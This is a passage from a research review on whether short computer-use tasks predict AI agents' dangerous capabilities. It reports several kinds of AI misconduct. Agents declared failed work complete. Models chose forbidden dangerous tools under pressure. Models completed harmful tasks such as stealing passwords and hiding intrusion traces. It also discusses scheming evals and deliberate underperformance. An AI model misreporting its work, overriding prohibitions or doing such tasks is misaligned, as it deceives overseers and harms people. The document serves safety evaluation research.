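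Qin and colleagues also followed one model through five stages of pretraining. Its success rate rose from 10.2% to 27.3% during the third stage, when the developers added agent transcripts to the training data and lengthened the text the model could handle. They made both changes at once, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. The rate rose only to 30.7% over the next two stages. Some versions of the model scored differently on the test even though their scores on conventional benchmarks had barely changed. Agent skill can jump within a single training run, and a proxy made of exam questions might miss the change.

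The ranking of models before post-training stayed the same after they all received the same light fine-tuning, which supports using the test as an early forecast. But commercial post-training is much more extensive and differs between developers, so it might change the ranking.

### The horizon residual

Even a perfect ranking of models would not show how often they finish long tasks. An agent that succeeds at most short tasks can still fail most long ones just because they give it more chances to make a mistake. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate this accumulation of errors from any extra difficulty that long tasks bring.

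An evaluator first divides a long task into stages that a script can check. The agent then attempts each stage from a prepared starting point at which all the earlier work is correct. If *qᵢ* is its success rate on stage *i*, the expected success rate for the whole task is the product

P(expected) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

The same agent, with the same tools and settings, also attempts the whole task from beginning to end. The horizon residual compares the two rates:

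Γ = ln(P(expected) / P(observed))

Suppose a task consists of four repairs and the agent succeeds at each one 80% of the time. The expected success rate is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. A result near 41% would mean that the long task adds no difficulty beyond the accumulation of errors. If the agent completes all four repairs only 10% of the time, the residual is ln(0.41 / 0.10), or about 1.41 nats (units on a natural logarithmic scale), which means that the agent succeeded about a quarter as often as its short-task results predicted. A negative residual would mean that it did better than predicted, perhaps because it noticed and fixed earlier mistakes.

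The residual measures the size of a gap but not its cause. The agent may have lost track of the goal, damaged the code with an early edit, or become confused by a long record of its own actions. Evaluators would have to change one thing at a time to find the cause, for example by clearing the agent's history between repairs. The residual also depends on how evaluators divide the task and prepare the starting points, and Peng and colleagues warn that two reasonable choices could give residuals with opposite signs.

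Precise estimates also take many runs. With 50 attempts at each repair and 50 at the whole task, the 95% interval around 1.41 would run from about 0.5 to 2.3 nats, so the agent could be doing 1.7 to 10 times worse than expected. The uncertainty would be even larger for a dangerous task that agents complete only once in a hundred attempts.

*Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* (Ududec, 2025) applies a similar idea to METR's time-horizon data, treating a long task as a sequence of steps that each add to the chance of failure. The toy model reproduces patterns in the correlations between different AI models' results that were missing from METR's original analysis, but it doesn't yet explain the differences between tasks.

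### How far short tasks overstate long ones

None of the nine studies that Peng and colleagues compared calculated a horizon residual by the full procedure, but two ran agents both on separate tasks and on the same tasks in sequence, which gives a rough idea of the gap.

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) assembled 100 chains of related bugs from 54 Python projects, nearly all with three bugs. In one condition, agents started each bug from code in which all the earlier ones had been correctly fixed. In the other, they started from code with their own previous changes. Across seven models, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs in the first condition and 36.5% in the second.

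Later bugs were no harder in themselves. Starting from correct code, GPT-5.5 fixed 61.2% of first bugs and 75.9% of third bugs. When it had to build on its own work, it fixed 62.5% of first bugs but only 28.2% of third bugs. Across all the models, agents in the simplest set-up failed on 663 later bugs, 318 of which the same agent had fixed when starting from correct code. Where Jin and colleagues could trace the cause to a particular file, the agent had usually left out part of an earlier repair, and had much less often changed too much. Letting agents keep the record of their earlier work made almost no difference on average.

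The gap is smaller when measured by the success rate for whole chains. Agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains when they started each bug from correct code, and in 17.0% when they worked in sequence. If 20.0% is the expected rate, the horizon residual is only about 0.16 nats. This is compatible with the larger gap because most of the extra failures occurred in chains where the agent had already made a mistake. The whole-chain rate matters more for an attack in which every step must succeed, and here the short-task results predicted it quite well. However, a chain of three bugs is short compared with a real intrusion.

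The second comparison shows a wider gap. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the development of seven open-source projects as 98 connected pieces of work. It scored agents on how much new functionality worked and how much existing functionality they broke. Scores exceeded 80% when agents did each piece separately, but no model got above 38.03% when it had to keep developing the same code. In this continuous work, no model fully completed more than 13.37% of the pieces. The agents kept adding features at a steady rate but could not keep the old ones working, and their early errors spread to everything that depended on them.

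| Study | Measure | Separate tasks | Continuous work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChainSWE | Bugs fixed | 58.9% | 36.5% |
| ChainSWE | Whole chains fixed | 20.0% | 17.0% |
| SWE-Milestone | Combined score | Over 80% | 38.03% at most |

Deng and colleagues' figures show that an agent can score more than twice as high on separate tasks as on continuous work. Nobody can calculate a horizon residual from these figures, because Deng and colleagues did not combine the separate scores into an expected rate for each whole project.

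Multiplying average success rates can also make an agent look too weak. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine current models 69 software projects with 5 to 15 dependent steps, each with a time limit of two to four hours. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of the steps. If the steps were independent, it would complete a typical eight-step project about 1% of the time, but it completed 18.5% of its attempts at whole projects.

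The difference arises because successes cluster. Across all nine models, agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a success and 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Some projects are easier than others, and a sound early design helps with later steps. This calculation is not a horizon residual, because the agents did every step within the continuous project. Zeng and colleagues leave the comparison with separately prepared steps to future work.

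The agents rarely failed for lack of time. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. Many agents had checked their work only against their own tests, which repeated their misreading of the instructions. A proxy made of short tasks with an obvious end point would hardly measure this weakness.

A proxy that overstates long-task success can still rank models well if it overstates every model's success by about the same proportion. In ChainSWE, the share of bugs fixed fell by 36% to 42% for all seven models, so an evaluator could have corrected for most of the gap. It is unknown whether a similar correction would work for attacks, where defenders can react to an agent's mistakes.

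### A proxy test with a safety target

The experiment closest to the one needed concerns scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers or users. In May 2024, Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI systems, built tests of two abilities that it thought scheming required: reasoning about oneself and keeping track of what others know. Later that year, it built tests of scheming itself. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) compares the two sets of results for 22 models, with 100 runs of each test per model.

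To give a useful early warning, the precursor tests would need to support the claim that any model scoring below one threshold on them also scores below another on the scheming tests. Apollo Research tried a hundred pairs of thresholds at each of three difficulty levels. Some pairs missed few dangerous cases, but often only because the claim was almost trivially true. The easy precursor tests were somewhat useful predictors, while the hard ones were useless or misleading. Apollo Research concluded that the tests were clearly not reliable enough for high-stakes decisions and recommended measuring the dangerous ability directly where possible.

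The hard precursor tasks often depended on a single unexpected insight. Even very capable models missed it and scored zero, so a low score did not show that a model lacked the underlying ability. Scheming scores were also hard to predict because the tests measured willingness as well as ability. Precursor scores had a correlation of 0.82 with a general capability score, while scheming scores had a correlation of only 0.41, which was not statistically significant. The precursor tasks' failure to predict scheming shows that a plausible account of what a dangerous behaviour requires is not enough to make a test predictive, but proxies might still predict results on tests that more purely measure ability, such as exploit writing.

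### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have used short, harmless agent tasks to predict a dangerous capability across many models. Existing work supports using proxies to rank similar models on software tasks, and in some cases to estimate their scores within a few points. It is so far an assumption that the same holds for cyberattacks or replication.

The missing experiment would start with generated computer tasks like those of Brown and colleagues, including some on a graphical desktop. The researchers would choose the tasks and the prediction formula before seeing any dangerous-capability results. They would then run the same models on simulated network attacks and on RepliBench, with equal elicitation effort. They would need to give partial credit for each stage, because it is hard to measure a correlation when many scores are zero, as in HackWorld.

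About 30 models from several developers would give a usable estimate. With that many, an observed correlation of 0.85 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.71 to 0.93. The researchers would also need to predict results for developers and later models left out of the fitting, and do so better than a forecast based only on release date and general capability. Also running each stage of the attacks from a prepared starting point would give the horizon residual, which would show whether short-task success overstates the danger.

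A set of virology questions would make a good control. If we reason from what an attack requires, persistence and adaptability should predict an agent's ability to replicate itself much better than they predict its knowledge of viruses. If the proxies predicted both equally well, they would probably be measuring how advanced a model is in general, and the theory of precursors would not improve on that as a predictor.

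## Models in which the skills come apart

Even when two skills correlate strongly across many models, an individual model can be good at one and poor at the other. Evaluators have to worry about such models because a computer-use score would miss one that hacks well but is mediocre at office work. Researchers can also study these models to learn which skills depend on each other, particularly when they create the imbalance by changing how they train a model.

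### Graphical computer use lagged far behind software

The largest known gap is between computer use in the narrow sense and work done in text or code. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, measured this gap using nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for leading models and some estimate of how long the tasks take people. It calculated a time horizon for each benchmark.

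METR had only overall success rates for OSWorld, so it could not measure how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It assumed the same rate of decline as on its own software tasks, where the odds of failure rise about 1.8-fold each time the task length doubles, and calculated the time horizon that would produce each score. When METR tested this shortcut on its own tasks, the results were within a factor of two of the full method's, and usually within 25%.

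Horizons on science questions, mathematics contests and programming ranged from 50 minutes to a little over 200. On OSWorld and WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, they were 40 to 100 times shorter, a few minutes at most, but were growing at a similar rate. METR put graphical computer use about two years behind. This follows from the size of the gap and the growth rate, since a 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, which take about 23 months at four months each.

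METR tentatively attributed the low scores to poor tooling. OSWorld's developers had examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them, often after the agent had planned the right steps. But poor tooling doesn't explain the low WebArena scores very well, because agents there could read the page's structure as text. METR also considered its OSWorld estimate highly uncertain. None of the nine benchmarks measured a dangerous capability. METR listed CVE-Bench (exploiting known software flaws) and ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) only as possible future additions.

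### Has the gap closed?

Agents no longer struggle with short graphical tasks. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified, well above the students' 72%, and according to Yutori the model had no separate channel for running code in that test. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) write in *cua-speedrun* that computer-use agents have recently overtaken people on many standard benchmarks, including difficult long tasks, and that speed and cost are now a key barrier to using them.

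On *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed only 20% to 24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes. Later models do better. Steel's leaderboard lists a strict score of 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, though Anthropic had modified the tasks and grading.

METR's shortcut gives a rough idea of the horizons these scores imply. If every task had the benchmark's median length *t*, a success rate of *p* would mean a horizon of

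h = t × (p / (1 − p))^1.15

where the exponent comes from METR's slope.

| Model and test | Median human time | Full success | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, OSWorld-Verified | 2 minutes | 86.0% | 16 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.8, OSWorld 2.0 | 1.6 hours | 20.6% | 20 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1, OSWorld 2.0 | 1.6 hours | 41.7% | 65 minutes |

METR had estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon on software tasks at 16 hours or more, 15 to 60 times as long as these horizons. So the gap may have narrowed only a little.

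The comparison is very rough. OSWorld-Verified can't measure a long horizon, because if a tenth of its tasks are faulty, a perfect agent would score 90% and appear to have a horizon of 25 minutes. OSWorld 2.0 is also harsh, because its strict score gives no credit for a nearly finished job. The reason agents fail has clearly changed, since on long jobs they now lose track or skip checks rather than misclick. Those weaknesses would also hamper an attack, so a graphical test is probably a better guide to hacking ability now than it was in 2025.

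### Would a graphical test have warned too late?

In 2025, a low computer-use score would have misled anyone who took it as a sign that agents lacked general agency. The score depends partly on hitting small buttons, which an agent that hacks from a command line never has to do. Suppose an agent plans a desktop task correctly 80% of the time but gets through all the clicks only 15% of the time. Its score is 12%. If its developer raises the clicking success rate to 95%, the score jumps to 76%, although the agent's planning, the part an attacker would want, hasn't improved. The low score understated the danger, and the jump would then have overstated how fast the danger was growing.

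The timing in 2026 depends on what would have counted as a warning. Suppose an evaluator had decided to issue a warning when an agent beat the students on OSWorld-Verified. On the official list that Yutori reproduces, a framework that combined two models and made ten attempts at each task did so in December 2025. The first single models to do it, Kimi K2.6 and the specialised Holo3, appeared on 20 April 2026. The warning would therefore have come four months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April if frameworks counted, or two weeks after the announcement if they didn't. An evaluator who waited for a model to fully complete half of OSWorld 2.0 would have waited longer, since even Fable 5.1 fell short of that.

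Setting a lower threshold would not reliably correct for the lag in graphical skill, because the lag depends on how hard developers work on clicking and screen reading, and they can improve both quickly. It would be safer to give agents a command line in the same test. *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) found that coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code can use one to solve many of the OSWorld tasks meant to test graphical skill, so poor clicking need not hide an agent's ability to plan.

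### Small models trained for graphical interfaces

Some small models have the opposite imbalance. EvoCUA-8B, from the Chinese company Meituan, and GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, from Alibaba, each have about 8 billion parameters and had extra training in operating graphical interfaces. They score 46.1% and 52.3% on OSWorld-Verified, above both Claude 4 Sonnet (43.9%) and Qwen3-VL-235B (38.1%), a general model about thirty times their size. Holo3, a specialised model with 35 billion parameters, scores 80.4%, eight points above Claude Sonnet 4.6.

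Some comparisons of this kind mean little. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*, a page that collects scores from different sources, lists GPT-5.2 at 8.6% and Gemini 3 Pro at 20.7%, far below both 8-billion-parameter models. The test set-ups differed, and GPT-5.2 probably scored so low because it lacked tools or was poorly matched to the test program.

The small models do much worse on unfamiliar desktop tasks. Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenComputer*, generated 1,000 new tasks in 33 applications, with scripts that inspect the state of each program afterwards. They compared success rates with the models' published OSWorld-Verified scores:

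| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OpenComputer | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 68.3% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | 64.4% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 58.8% | 80% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 56.2% | 32.3% | 57% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 52.3% | 5.7% | 11% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 46.1% | 10.9% | 24% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 41.8% | 7.8% | 19% |

OSWorld and OpenComputer scores correlate at 0.96, but a straight line fitted to them predicts a score of 21% for GUI-Owl on OpenComputer, nearly four times its actual score. An evaluator who saw only the correlation would have relied far too heavily on OSWorld to predict this model's performance.

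Small size may be the main cause of the drop, rather than specialised training, because Qwen-3.5-9B is a general model and lost about as much of its score as EvoCUA-8B did. GUI-Owl is an exception, because it scores ten points higher than Qwen-3.5-9B on OSWorld but slightly lower on the new tasks. This suggests that some of its training helped with OSWorld in particular.

Nobody appears to have published a cyber or biology score for either EvoCUA-8B or GUI-Owl-1.5-8B. The closest evidence comes from HackWorld, where UI-TARS 1.5, another small model trained for graphical interfaces, solved none of the tasks, but most of the large general models also solved none. An 8-billion-parameter model is probably poor at hacking whatever its OSWorld score, though without test results this is a guess. If it is right, using OSWorld to screen for danger would wrongly flag these models.

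### Why interventions reveal more about cause

When Claude beats Qwen at both office work and hacking, any difference between them could be the cause, including size, training data, release date and the skill of the developer's staff. Statistical corrections can account for a few of these, but only if someone has measured them. In an intervention, a researcher changes one part of a model's training and tests the model before and after. If nothing else changed, the change in training caused any difference in the results.

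The effect on a second skill can then be expressed as a transfer rate:

transfer = (change in the other skill) / (change in computer use)

For example, if extra desktop training raised a model's OSWorld score by 10 points and its hacking score by 4, the transfer rate would be 0.4. A rate near zero would mean developers can improve a model's computer use without making it better at hacking, even if the two scores correlate at 0.9 across models now on the market.

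Xue, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *EvoCUA*, carried out half of this experiment. They had a program write tens of thousands of desktop tasks, each with a script to check the result. Existing models attempted the tasks, and the researchers trained them on their successes and on corrections of their mistakes. Xue and colleagues then tested three of the trained models on OSWorld-Verified and on general benchmarks such as MMMU, which has university-level questions with images:

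| Starting model | Change on OSWorld-Verified | Change on MMMU | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | +15.5 points | −12.0 points | −0.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | +15.7 points | −10.0 points | −0.6 |
| OpenCUA-72B | About +10.7 points | −1.5 points | −0.1 |

All three models got much better at using a desktop, and none got better at MMMU. But learning to use a desktop may not be what made the Qwen models worse at answering questions. Xue and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the general data they mixed in, which lacked the step-by-step reasoning typical of the Qwen models. On general benchmarks, the 32B version's answers became about 30% shorter. The data better matched OpenCUA-72B, which kept nearly all of its general ability.

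Some of the gain on OSWorld has no obvious use outside a graphical interface. For the 32B model, nearly a third of the gain came from redefining the actions available to the agent. Xue and colleagues mention triple-clicking and Shift-key shortcuts, and an agent can hardly do some spreadsheet tasks without them. At the same time, the model's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating items on a screen, fell from 57.1% to 49.8%.

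These results count against the "deep" account of the general factor, in which developers can improve performance only by raising one underlying ability. Xue and colleagues did not test hacking or knowledge of pathogens, so the results are not direct evidence about danger. EvoCUA-32B and the Qwen model it started from are both open, so any evaluator could run both on the same hacking exercises and calculate the transfer rate. Testing another copy of the Qwen model, given the same amount of extra training on unrelated material, would show whether any difference came from training on desktop tasks in particular.

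### Removing hazardous knowledge before training

In a much cleaner intervention, described in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on the same amount of text. They trained one on the full data. For the others, they first removed documents related to knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon.

The filter used a list of technical terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. One version removed every document that contained at least two of these terms. A milder version sent those documents to a small classifier, which judged whether they were about the subject. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training data. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used in training.

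O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with the biology part of WMDP, but had to fix the test first because always choosing the longest answer would get 46% right, when random guessing should get 25%. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they had the model rate each possible answer without seeing the others.

On this second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general tests, including reading, everyday physical reasoning and the 53 non-biology subjects of a large knowledge exam, did not noticeably decline. Yet among the chat models in *Safetywashing*, general scores and WMDP biology scores had correlated at 0.88. That correlation existed because developers trained all those models on much the same kinds of text. A developer can break the correlation by filtering its training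 data, and nobody could detect this from the model's general score. Conversely, a developer should be able to add unusual amounts of pathogen research without changing the general score much.

The experiment doesn't show how filtering affects computer use. O'Brien and colleagues left out the training that turns a language model into an assistant or agent and tested only answers to single questions. Removing virology papers probably doesn't make a model worse at tasks like filling in spreadsheets, but nobody has tested this.

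### How long the removal lasts

The filtered models still lacked the knowledge after O'Brien and colleagues trained them further on about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) of the kind of material they had removed, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this further training more than ten times as well as models whose only safeguards were added after the original training.

Adding such safeguards is one form of "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. O'Brien and colleagues used a method called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing when a hazardous topic comes up. It worked about as well as filtering at first, but its effect faded quickly when they trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same training did not weaken the effect of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues also report that others could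 consistently undo earlier unlearning methods within several hundred steps of further training.

A low hazardous-knowledge score can therefore mean that a model never learned the material, as with the filtered model, or that it still has much of the material in a form that a little training could bring back, as with the circuit-broken one. An evaluator who tested only the finished models would see similar scores. For models whose weights are public, the test would need to include some retraining, because an attacker could retrain the model too.

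O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions and found that filtered models answered them well when given the abstract of a scientific paper containing each answer. An agent that can search the web and read papers could regain some of the missing knowledge in the same way, so general computer skill may partly make up for a gap in specialist knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues note that this would probably give an attacker little extra help, since a person could do the same search. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the supplied papers, but no defence the researchers tried worked when an attacker also retrained the model.

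Hacking knowledge would be harder than pathogen research to filter out of training data without reducing general ability. Pathogen research is a small and fairly distinct part of the written record, but much of the knowledge needed to exploit a program is also needed to write and repair one. A filter strict enough to make a model bad at hacking might therefore make it bad at programming too.

### Where Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from

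Anthropic's account of its own model fits this view that hacking is closely related to programming. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for these abilities. They attribute them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and say the same improvements made the model better at both exploiting and repairing flaws.

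The ability to write exploits improved abruptly between the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview. Anthropic asked both to write working exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic also had the models look for crashes in about a thousand open-source projects and graded the crashes on five levels of severity. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and went no higher, while Mythos Preview reached the highest level, full control of the program, on ten separate programs.

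In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, Millidge (2026) doubts that a general advance was the main cause of the model's cyber skills. He suspects that Mythos was the first model to have serious, explicit reinforcement learning on cyber tasks, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. If he is right, the scarce ingredients are good practice environments and data rather than model size or computing power. He expects that open models could soon acquire similar skills.

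Anthropic's statement deserves more weight than Millidge's inference from outside, because Anthropic knows how it trained the model. But the statement is narrow, since training a model to fix bugs, analyse crashes or pass security-related coding tests could teach much of what an exploit requires, even if nobody set out to teach exploitation. Anthropic had also deliberately worked on defensive cyber skills for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

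The size of the jump is inconclusive because an exploit takes many steps, and a moderate gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing them all.

The earlier trend also doesn't show whether cyber skill comes from general capability or from specific training. AISI called Mythos Preview a step up at a time when cyber performance was already improving rapidly, and noted that two years earlier the best models could barely do beginner-level tasks. Sceptics cited by Epoch AI pointed out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This could mean that any sufficiently capable model acquires the skill, or that OpenAI also trained for it.

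Anthropic could test whether the model's skill at writing exploits depends on security-related training by training a version without those tasks and measuring how well it writes exploits. If it still wrote them well, that would be good evidence that ordinary coding and agent scores predict the skill. If it mostly lost the skill, evaluators would learn more from asking developers what they had trained their models to do than from those scores.

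Mythos Preview was far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on a cyberattack test but only slightly ahead on a desktop test. In R&D World's table, Mythos Preview scored 85.4% on OSWorld-Verified, the desktop test, and Opus 4.8 scored 83.4%. On CyScenarioBench, Mythos Preview completed attacks nearly twice as often as Opus 4.8.

### GPT-6 Astra's uneven gains

GPT-6 Astra is a more recent case in which hacking skill improved more than general ability. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents, noted that Astra only matched its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an independent composite of general benchmarks. Its coding scores rose by a few points or not at all. But OpenAI reports that its success rate on ExploitGym, another test of turning known flaws into working exploits, rose from 30.3% to 42.4%. Its success rate on the newest flaws in ExploitBench rose roughly sevenfold. OpenAI placed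 Astra at its "Critical" threshold, but an evaluator who monitored only the composite would have seen no reason for concern.

Astra did improve at computer use. Its partial score on OSWorld 2.0 was 72.6%, and Yutori lists Sol at 62.7%, although the two runs may not have used the same tasks and settings. OpenAI also says Astra did better than Sol while taking about 47% less time per task. For this pair of models, a test of long computer jobs would have been a better warning than a general score. This may be because long desktop jobs and exploits both depend on persistence and on recovering from mistakes, but OpenAI could equally have trained Astra separately for each. We can't tell which explanation is right from a single pair of models.

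## Tests with harmful computer tasks

Some benchmarks give agents harmful tasks on an ordinary desktop or at a command line, so a single test involves both computer skill and danger. An agent must be willing as well as able to complete such a task, and one that refuses gets the same zero for completion as one that tries and fails. Even if more skilled agents completed more of the harmful tasks, that would not by itself show that computer skill predicts dangerous capability.

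### CUAHarm at the command line

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CUAHarm, a set of 104 harmful requests. Half are computer tasks, such as stealing passwords, tampering with records or hiding traces of an intrusion. The other half are requests that people also make to chatbots, such as writing fake news. For the computer tasks, the agent works in an isolated virtual machine, has the administrator's password and can take up to 15 steps. A script then checks the state of the machine, as in OSWorld.

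Tian and colleagues gave nine models one attempt at each of the 52 computer tasks. They counted refusals separately, so we can also work out how often each model succeeded when it did not refuse:

| Model | Completed | Refused | Success rate on tasks not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 28 | 23 | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 29 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47 | 1 | 92% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 16 | 86% |
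| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44 | 0 | 85% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 42 | 1 | 82% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27 | 19 | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 15 | 81% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34 | 5 | 72% |

GPT-5 completed the fewest tasks, but only because it refused more than half of them. It failed one of the 23 it did not refuse. The three newest models have the three highest success rates excluding refusals, although two of them rank near the bottom in tasks completed.

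The HackWorld study gives OSWorld scores for four of these models (GPT-4o and the three Claude models). Across these models, the OSWorld score has a correlation of −0.16 with the number of harmful tasks completed and 0.96 with the success rate on tasks not refused. Four models are too few to establish a relation (the 95% interval around 0.96 runs from just below zero to almost 1), but the example shows that refusals can completely hide such a relation.

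Leaving out refused tasks could be misleading if models tend to refuse the hardest ones. Tian and colleagues checked this indirectly by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet harmless versions of the tasks with the same structure and difficulty. It refused none of them and completed 83%, close to the 86% in the table.

The tasks are also fairly easy. Most runs finished within 8 to 10 steps, and an agent that already has the administrator's password does not need to break in. CUAHarm therefore tests ordinary system administration with a harmful purpose. We should expect scores on it to rise with computer-use skill when agents don't refuse, but this would be weak evidence of whether the same agents could get into a defended network.

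### Graphical agents and UI-TARS-1.5

Tian and colleagues also ran the nine models with screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The models completed an average of 28% of the computer tasks this way, compared with 65% at the command line. Agents that started badly often opened an irrelevant program and could not get out of it.

UI-TARS-1.5, a system specialised for graphical interfaces, completed 42% of the tasks, 14 points more than the plain models' average. Tian and colleagues conclude that a better agentic framework also increases the risk of misuse. But refusals account for about half of the gap. UI-TARS-1.5 refused only 4% of the tasks, while the plain models refused about 25% on average. On tasks they did not refuse, UI-TARS-1.5 succeeded 44% of the time and the plain models 37%.

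Two plain models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did better than UI-TARS-1.5. Some of UI-TARS-1.5's success came from opening a terminal and typing the right command, which is computer use in the broad sense.

Google's two models make a cleaner comparison because they hardly ever refused, so willingness can't explain the difference in their results. With a graphical screen, Gemini 1.5 Pro completed 40% of the harmful tasks and the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 88%. At the command line, where the older model was already competent, the rate rose only from 85% to 90%.

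### Intention and completion in RiOSWorld

In *RiOSWorld*, Yang, Shao and colleagues tried to separate what agents set out to do from what they achieved. They built 492 tasks on top of OSWorld. In 254 of them, the danger is in the agent's surroundings, such as a fake website or a misleading pop-up. In the other 238, the user asks for something risky or harmful. OS-Harm, which has 150 tasks, also builds on OSWorld.

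Each of ten models worked from screenshots for up to 15 steps. A language model read the agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether the agent intended the risky act. A script checked whether the act happened. On average, agents showed the intention in 84.9% of tasks and completed the act in 59.6%.

The obvious reading is that the 25-point gap measures a lack of skill, and that better agents will close it. Some of the detailed results fit this:

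| Type of task | Intention | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful system commands | 91.3% | 84.0% |
| Malicious code | 93.8% | 87.1% |
| Fake account log-ins | 84.9% | 20.5% |
| Unethical social media posts | 87.7% | 21.5% |

The gap is small when the agent mainly has to write text or code, but large when it has to navigate a website. If the agents could operate graphical interfaces as well as they write commands, they would probably complete many more of the harmful acts.

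But skill can also lower the completion rate. Agents often tried to close a pop-up, missed the small button and clicked on the pop-up itself, which counted as completing the risky act. A more accurate agent would have closed the pop-up. "Intention" is also an imprecise label for an agent that trusts a fake website, because the agent may not have noticed the fraud.

The results for individual models do not show that more capable models do more harm. On risky requests from users, GPT-4.1 had the highest rate of intention, but GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, had the highest rate of completion. Yang and colleagues also favoured tasks that often triggered the risk in their own trials, and they made some tasks easier because agents were still poor at using a desktop. The averages therefore apply to a selected set of tasks, not to ordinary use.

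### Measuring willingness alone

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what a model can do from what it would do if it had the means, so its test requires as little skill as possible. The agent gets a job and two simulated tools, either of which is supposed to finish it. One tool is safe, but the other does something dangerous, and the instructions forbid its use and explain the consequences. Calling a tool takes almost no skill, so a model can choose the dangerous one even if it could never carry out the dangerous act itself.

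The safe tool always returns an error. If the agent does not turn to the forbidden tool, it receives up to 12 increasingly urgent messages about, for example, a deadline or a financial loss. Each of the 979 scenarios has six kinds of pressure, for a total of 5,874 tests in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation.

On average, twelve models chose the forbidden tool in 18.6% of cases without pressure and 46.9% under pressure. The rates under pressure ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name but left the warning in place, the average rose to 64.2%. The models' abilities were the same in every condition, so the change came from the situation and the wording.

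Willingness had almost no relation to general ability, as measured by the models' ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The correlation was about 0.10 in size. With 12 models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.10 runs from about −0.50 to 0.64, so a moderate relation in either direction remains possible. If willingness is unrelated to ability, it adds noise to any test that mixes the two and makes computer skill look like a worse predictor of harm than it is. The same problem affected Apollo Research's scheming tests.

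To measure ability, evaluators can switch off a model's safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* describes a test in which AISI did this on its hardest simulated company network, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Sol's failure is much better evidence of inability than a zero on a test where it could have refused. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and Sol on this test is also far larger than Astra's lead of about ten points on OSWorld 2.0.

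### How a link can disappear or appear

Refusal, weak elicitation (too little effort to bring out what a model can do) and deliberate underperformance can all make a measured score lower than a model's true ability. All three can be written in the same way:

measured score = true ability × share that shows

For a model that refuses 30% of tasks, regardless of their difficulty, the share that shows is 70%. The effect on a correlation depends on whether this share falls or rises as models get better at ordinary computer tasks. Here are four invented models:

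| Model | Ordinary score | Real link: true ability | Share that shows | Measured | No link: true ability | Share that shows | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 100% | 20% | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 75% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| C | 60% | 60% | 50% | 30% | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| D | 80% | 80% | 25% | 20% | 40% | 100% | 40% |

The measured correlation is zero in the first case, even though the ability to do harm rises exactly in step with ordinary skill. The correlation is 1 in the second case, even though all four models are equally able to do harm.

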